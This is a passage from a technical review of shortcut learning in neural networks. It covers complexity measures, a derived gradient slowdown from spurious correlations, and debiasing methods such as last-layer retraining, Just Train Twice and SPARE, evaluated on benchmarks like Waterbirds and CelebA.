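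The same experiments suggest why noise and complexity might go together in real data. If each input bit flips with probability p, a function's output changes with probability at most p times its average sensitivity. At p = 0.1, the output changes 14 per cent of the time for a majority of three bits, 18 per cent for XOR and 45 per cent for a parity of ten bits. Noise in the input therefore makes complex features less predictive than simple ones. Paren's design removes this link by fixing predictivity at every length, which is useful for an experiment but may be unlike most real data.

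### Whether the measures correlate in practice

Paren expects the measures to correlate, except in specially constructed cases, because each reflects how much information it takes to describe a function. This is compatible with the drastic differences that Qiu and colleagues object to, since measures can be defined quite differently and still correlate.

They also have different definitions in mind. Qiu and colleagues give piece count and noise as their examples. Paren's list includes piece count, low frequency, the number of parameters a model needs, decodability before training, low-dimensional projections, shortest programs and V-information, but not noise or amplification. Neither of those two fits the argument about description, because multiplying a feature by 64 adds almost nothing to the description of the rule, and in the theory of Marty and colleagues, noise lengthens the description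 of the labels instead of the rule.

Even for the measures on the list, the argument is weaker than it looks. Description length orders the parities correctly among themselves, but it puts the parity and the watermarks in the wrong order. Once one knows that the rule is a parity of half the bits, it takes about 14 bits to specify which half of a 16-bit string matters and about 19 bits for a 22-bit string. Paren's MLP needed ten times as much data for the longer string. The Transformer was still at chance on 24-bit strings after 300,000 steps on 240,000 examples, although the rule takes only about 21 bits to specify. Marty and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, memorised which of two sets each of 100 watermarks belonged to, which takes about 100 bits to specify even if one already has the patterns.

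Even highly correlated measures can disagree about which of two features is easier, which is usually the comparison that matters for shortcut learning. If two measures' scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, they would rank about one pair of features in seven in opposite orders. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be one pair in three.

### Evidence from natural images

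No published experiment appears to score the same natural features by piece count, noise, degree and strength, and then check which score predicts the features a trained network uses. Such an experiment would need substitutes for piece count and degree, since nobody can calculate them for photographs.

Fel and colleagues came closest to testing whether the measures agree. They compared their V-information score for features of an ImageNet network with a measure of how redundantly the network represents each feature, and found that the two were correlated. Both measures describe the activations of a trained network, so the correlation is little evidence about measures that start from the data. Fel and colleagues also assume that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear decoder to read. If a network temporarily stores a feature in some other form, their score will overstate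 the feature's complexity.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested agreement on whole images. It ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the probability density that various models assigned to them, then compared these rankings with two measures of complexity, the length of the compressed JPEG file and the amount of change between neighbouring pixels. Simpler images generally received higher density. The rank correlations with JPEG length ranged from 0.58 for I-JEPA, a model trained without labels, to 0.90 for PixelCNN++, which predicts images pixel by pixel. With pixel change, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. The choice of measure mattered more for some models than others. For PixelCNN++, the correlation was 0.90 with JPEG length but 0.55 with pixel change, while for iGPT, another model that predicts pixels in sequence, it was 0.73 with both.

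DINOv2 was an exception, as its rankings had almost no correlation with those of three of the other models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of the images. Their results show that rough measures of complexity can agree fairly well on natural data, but the complexity of an image is different from the complexity of a feature in it. A photograph of a cow in tall grass may compress badly because of the grass, even though the grass's colour may be the easiest feature in the image.

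A direct test could use photographs with many labelled attributes, such as the celebrity pictures in CelebA:

1. Select images so that each attribute is equally common and no two attributes are correlated.
2. Score each attribute separately by every measure that works on photographs. These could include the number of bits a new network needs to learn it, its decodability from an untrained network, the area it covers, and how quickly accuracy falls as one adds noise to the pixels. The width of the smallest network that can learn it could stand in for piece count.
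3. Calculate the rank correlations between the measures, and list the pairs of attributes that they put in opposite orders.
4. For each of those pairs, train networks on images where the two attributes always agree with each other and with the label. Then test the networks on images where the attributes conflict.

The third step would test Paren's claim, and the fourth would show which measure predicts the attribute a network uses. Repeating the fourth step with several architectures would show whether the answer depends on the architecture. The 2026 contests between text features resemble this last step, but their strength scores came from the contests themselves.

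## Whether an easy feature blocks the core feature or only delays it

In their slab experiments, Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored the complex features altogether. Qiu and colleagues found that networks trained on Boolean data eventually learned the core feature, even when an easier spurious feature agreed with it on 99 per cent of examples. If an easy feature only delays the core one, a designer can train for longer or look for the core feature inside the trained network, but if it blocks the core feature, the designer needs different data or a different training method.

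### How long the delay lasts

Qiu and colleagues counted how many epochs, each of 10,000 fresh examples, a network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95. Core correlation is the correlation between the network's predictions and the core feature on balanced data, where the spurious feature does not predict the label. At 0.95, 97.5 per cent of the predictions are right.

Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one still slowed learning noticeably. Training time changed little as the confounder strength λ rose to about 0.8, then increased steeply. At λ = 0.99, the network still fitted the core feature perfectly, given enough time.

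With a limited dataset, the delay also lowered the final accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many parity runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Vasudeva and colleagues found that, on the same kind of Boolean data, models trained with Adam learned the core feature better than those trained with SGD.

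### Deriving the slowdown

Suppose that one part of a network has learned the spurious feature, while the rest still outputs almost nothing. The slowdown then follows in four steps:

1. A network that knows only the spurious feature has the lowest loss when it gives the label suggested by that feature a probability of λ, because the suggestion is right that often.
2. Under the logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. If λ is 0.9, this is 0.1 for a majority example and 0.9 for a minority example.
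3. Majority examples make up 90 per cent of the data, so their total pull is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For minority examples it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two groups pull equally hard, as they would in balanced data.
4. The sum is 0.18, or 2λ(1 − λ) in general. Without a spurious correlation, the network would begin by giving each label a probability of one half, and the total pull would be 0.5.

Dividing the two totals gives the factor by which the spurious feature shrinks the gradient on the core feature:

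4λ(1 − λ)

Qiu and colleagues derive this factor for the moment when the network has learned only the spurious feature. The slowdown eases later. In their formula for the later stage, the core feature adds γ_c to the score of the correct label, while the spurious feature adds γ_s on majority examples and subtracts it on minority ones. When γ_c is large and γ_s minimises the loss, the formula approaches 2√(λ(1 − λ)), the square root of the first factor.

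| Confounder strength λ | Core gradient at first | Core gradient late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If progress were proportional to the gradient, learning with a gradient 0.04 times as large would take about 25 times as long. This is only a rough estimate, because the argument covers one moment in training, but the numbers fit the observation that λ hardly matters until about 0.8.

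The factor contains no term for the spurious feature's complexity. The feature's predictivity determines how severe the slowdown is, and its ease determines how early the slowdown begins. This helps explain why spurious features nearly as complex as the core feature do harm. The network takes longer to learn them, but once it has, they weaken the core gradient as much as simple ones do.

### Separate neurons, and a feature that stays

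In the Boolean networks, hidden neurons that developed large weights on the spurious bits early in training mostly kept them, and the core feature emerged later in other neurons. In a four-layer network, the neurons that encoded the core feature in one layer took input mainly from those that encoded it in the layer below.

A spurious neuron does not switch to the core feature if its weights on the spurious bits are large enough that those bits alone determine whether it is active. The core bits are balanced for every setting of the spurious bits, so their effects on the gradient cancel. Qiu and colleagues prove this for a network whose core part responds equally strongly to every input. They add that a small network may never learn the core feature, because the spurious neurons occupy part of its capacity.

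The evidence for separate neurons in image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. Predicting the bird relied on 135 neurons and predicting the background on 72, with only 6 in common. But 1,622 neurons were active before retraining, and drawing 135 and 72 of them at random would also give an overlap of about 6, so the result does not show that training keeps the two features apart.

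The network also tends to retain the spurious feature after learning the core one. At high λ, Qiu and colleagues could still decode the spurious feature from the last hidden layer after long training, even with a penalty on large weights. At a λ of about 0.6, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the core one.

The loss function explains much of this. Before the network learns the core feature, the value of γ_s that minimises the loss is log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 2.2 at λ = 0.9 and 0.4 at λ = 0.6. As γ_c grows without limit, this value falls by half, to 1.1 at λ = 0.9, although Qiu and colleagues state that it falls to zero. The network classifies minority examples correctly once γ_c exceeds γ_s, and discarding the spurious feature completely then brings no further benefit.

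This persistence may depend on the learning rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked neurons in networks trained on Colored MNIST. At a high learning rate, neurons dominated by the class tended to stay that way, but large updates, presumably caused by errors on minority examples, repeatedly reset neurons dominated by the spurious feature.

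### When a delay becomes permanent

The slowdown factor may reconcile the two sides, although this is an inference that neither group reports. In the main slab experiments, no training example contradicted the simple feature, which corresponds to λ = 1, where the factor is zero. In the Boolean experiments at λ = 0.99, nearly half of the batches of 64 fresh examples contained at least one exception, so the model kept seeing new exceptions that the core feature could explain.

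Even at λ = 1, the gradient does not vanish immediately. It would be zero only if the network predicted every label with probability 1, and under the logistic loss its confidence grows more and more slowly. The network could still partly learn a core feature that is easy enough before the gradient becomes negligible.

The noisy linear experiment of Shah and colleagues is a harder test, because the networks ignored the slabs even though the simple feature was uninformative on 10 per cent of examples. The same reasoning predicts only a delay here. A network that made the best use of the linear feature would be almost certain of the labels for the other 90 per cent, and would give each label a probability of one half on the uninformative examples. The remaining pull would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, a tenth of its normal size.

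The delay probably became permanent because those networks trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset and memorised most of its uninformative examples. Once a network is certain of a memorised example, that example no longer changes the weights, so the network loses its only remaining signal for learning the core feature. Yang and colleagues likewise note that when minority groups are small, the complex functions a network learns late in training overfit them. When a network trains on fresh data instead, memorising one exception does not help it classify the next.

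On this account, whether a network trained on a finite dataset learns the core feature depends on whether it memorises the exceptions first. The poor results of the parity runs on 20,000 fixed examples fit this account, as does Marty and colleagues' finding that more data can make networks switch to a more accurate feature. Repeating the noisy linear experiment with new examples in every batch would test the account directly. If the networks still ignored the slabs after a very long time, memorisation could not be the cause.

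Theory has not yet proved that an easy feature permanently blocks the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained on fresh batches. The core feature is the XOR of two bits, and the spurious feature is a third bit. The spurious weights first line up with the output weights, then grow exponentially. The network's confidence on majority examples then slows all further learning and suppresses the XOR feature.

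They prove that, after a training time comparable to what the network would need to learn XOR alone, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority and zero on the minority as the number d of input bits grows. The delay therefore outlasts normal training, but the theorem does not show that the network would never learn XOR. The theorem also requires the minority's share of the data to shrink faster than 1/log d. For a minority of constant size, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR in separate neurons and keeps the spurious feature.

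### Core features inside image networks

A network can represent the core feature and still give it too little weight in its final decision. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests for this using the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1. The bottom half held the core feature, which distinguished a 7 from a 9, a coat from a dress, or a car from a truck.

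When the top digit always matched the label in training, a ResNet-20 had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Yet a linear classifier fitted to its last convolutional layer recovered the core feature well for the digits and the clothes, though it fell well short for the cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the label 99 or 95 per cent of the time, the classifier recovered all three core features almost as well as a network trained without the spurious half.

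Whether an easy feature blocks the core feature depends on both how strongly the easy feature correlates with the label and how much simpler it is than the core feature. If the easy feature matches the label in every training example, a network may still learn a simple core feature but miss a more complex one. When some examples broke the correlation, training on CIFAR-10's car and truck pictures still left a recoverable core feature, even though the dataset has only about 10,000 of these pictures for training. This suggests that networks do not always memorise the exceptions instead of learning the core feature.

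Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds data in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test images but 94 per cent when they replaced the background with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5 per cent.

These results led to a simple corrective method, which they call deep feature reweighting:

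1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which every group is equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

The table compares worst-group accuracy before and after. It also includes group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues that focuses training on the groups with the highest loss and needs a group label for every training example. The last two datasets are text. In MultiNLI, negation words are a spurious sign that two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are a spurious sign that a comment is toxic.

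| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Last layer retrained (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether group DRO learns better features or only weights them better. Before they retrained the last layer, the model trained with group DRO scored 90.6 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds, and the model trained the ordinary way scored 68.8 per cent. After retraining, the group DRO model scored 90.0 per cent and the ordinary model 91.1 per cent. On every dataset they tested, special training methods such as group DRO improved the result by at most 1 to 2 per cent once the last layer had been retrained.

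Qiu and colleagues measured how retraining changes the weights in the Boolean networks. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight of the core neurons was 1.6 times that of the spurious neurons before retraining and 57 times afterwards. Retraining on the original biased data also helped, but the ratio rose only to 3.6.

Waterbirds, however, is poor evidence that the core feature survives competition with an easy one. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and left the other layers unchanged. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent after full training on Waterbirds. A ConvNext Large network, pretrained on a bigger set of photographs that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94 per cent with its pretrained layers unchanged and 94.3 per cent after full training. The bird features therefore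 came mostly from pretraining, and networks that started from random weights did badly.

CelebA is better evidence because training on the target data improved the representation of hair colour in every model tested, and networks that started from random weights were only a little worse than pretrained ones.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows more precisely what a network can lose. Du always paired one digit with a photograph of a car or a cat, and another digit with a photograph of a truck or a dog. The label named the object in the photograph, so the digit narrowed four options to two. The network then only needed the photograph to tell whether the object was a vehicle or an animal.

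When Du mixed digits and photographs freely at test, the network identified the correct object 49.2 per cent of the time, but distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8 per cent of the time. Retraining the last layer raised object accuracy to 68.1 per cent, still well below the 87.8 per cent achieved by a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had kept the distinction between vehicles and animals, which training required, but had partly lost the distinctions it could always make from the digit during training.

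Last-layer retraining remains a common starting point. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness. The method in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) also freezes a network trained in the ordinary way, and explicitly requires that the core signal still be recoverable from it.

### Methods that rely on an early lead

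Retraining the last layer normally requires examples whose groups are known. Other methods try to find the minority group automatically, and depend on a stage of training when the network has learned the spurious feature but not yet the core one.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the best-known of these:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs.
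2. List the training examples it misclassifies.
3. Repeat each of these examples a chosen number of times in the training data.
4. Train a second network on the enlarged data.

If the first network has learned only the background, it misclassifies waterbirds on land, and those images then appear more often in the second network's training. This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and from 47.2 to 81.1 per cent on CelebA.

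The method depends heavily on when the first network stops training. On Waterbirds it worked well when that network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose the settings using a validation set with group labels. When they instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5 per cent, lower than with ordinary training.

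SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, looks at the network's outputs instead of its errors:

1. Train a network for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, sort the examples into clusters with similar outputs. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are determines their number.
3. Give each example a sampling weight that falls as its cluster gets larger.
4. Train with these weights, so that small clusters appear more often than their size would suggest.

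The clusters form because, early in training, a strong spurious feature pushes the model's outputs towards the correct label on majority examples and away from it on minority examples. On Waterbirds, SPARE reached 91.6 per cent worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.1 per cent for Just Train Twice in the same tests. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, SPARE reached 76.9 per cent and Just Train Twice 55.8 per cent. Just Train Twice found too few minority examples on UrbanCars and gave them so much weight that reducing one bias increased the other.

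SPARE also found a natural spurious correlation in a subset of ImageNet. It separated insects on green leaves from other insects, and Yang and colleagues saw that the network classified many frogs as insects. Training with SPARE's weights raised accuracy on the minority of frogs from 80.8 to 92.3 per cent.

### Features learned at the same time

Parities suit these two methods almost perfectly, because the network learns the short spurious parity long before the core one, and in between it misclassifies exactly the examples on which the two parities disagree. Qiu and colleagues found that both methods also identified the minority well on data with a similar early spike, such as Colored MNIST.

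They then tried two harder datasets. The first paired a 10-bit spurious staircase with a 14-bit core staircase. In the second, each image stacked a photograph of a cat or dog with one of a car or truck, and the animal was the core feature. On both datasets, the networks learned the two features during the same period, so the errors at any stopping time included both minority examples and majority examples the network had not yet learned.

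The Jaccard score between the inferred and true minorities, which is the number of examples in both divided by the number in either, stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time. A score of 0.5 is harder to reach than it sounds. If the minority is 10 per cent of the data, a network that is wrong on 90 per cent of the minority and right on 90 per cent of the majority scores only 0.09/0.19, or 0.47.

A method can work despite a low Jaccard score. The figures that Liu and colleagues give for Waterbirds imply an error set of about 257 images, more than half of them waterbirds on water, which belong to the majority. The set's Jaccard score would be about 0.3, but the method still worked because waterbirds are rare in the data, and training on more of them helped regardless of background.

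The final accuracies therefore matter more. On balanced test data, uncorrected networks were 78 per cent accurate on the staircases and 69 per cent on the photographs. Four correction methods that infer the minority gave accuracies between 35 and 64 per cent on the staircases and between 39 and 58 per cent on the photographs. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy to 81 per cent on the staircases and 78 per cent on the photographs, though that method had the advantage of known groups.

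With good validation data, Just Train Twice should do no worse than ordinary training, because the two are the same when each misclassified example is included only once. Careful tuning could therefore have prevented the damage, but it could not have identified which examples belong to the minority.

The choice of definition affects whether we should expect these methods to work. By Fourier degree, the spurious staircase is simpler than the core one (10 against 14), which would suggest that they should. But both staircases have leap 1, which suggests that a network will learn them at similar speeds. The methods need a large gap in learning time for the network in question, and a lower score on a complexity measure does not guarantee one.

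Recent tests provide little evidence about such cases, because most use the standard benchmarks. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists Just Train Twice at 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 81.1 per cent on CelebA, the same figures as in the original paper. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports new runs on two other datasets. On its version of Colored MNIST, Just Train Twice averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 69.6 per cent, compared with 88.3 per cent for group DRO. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, its worst-group accuracy was also 69.6 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for group DRO.

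New methods still build on the finding that a network learns the spurious feature faster at first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this, but in a simplified model of training that is close to linear. In its account, this happens when the spurious feature is frequent in the data and stronger than the core one. Two staircases of similar difficulty do not meet the condition on strength.
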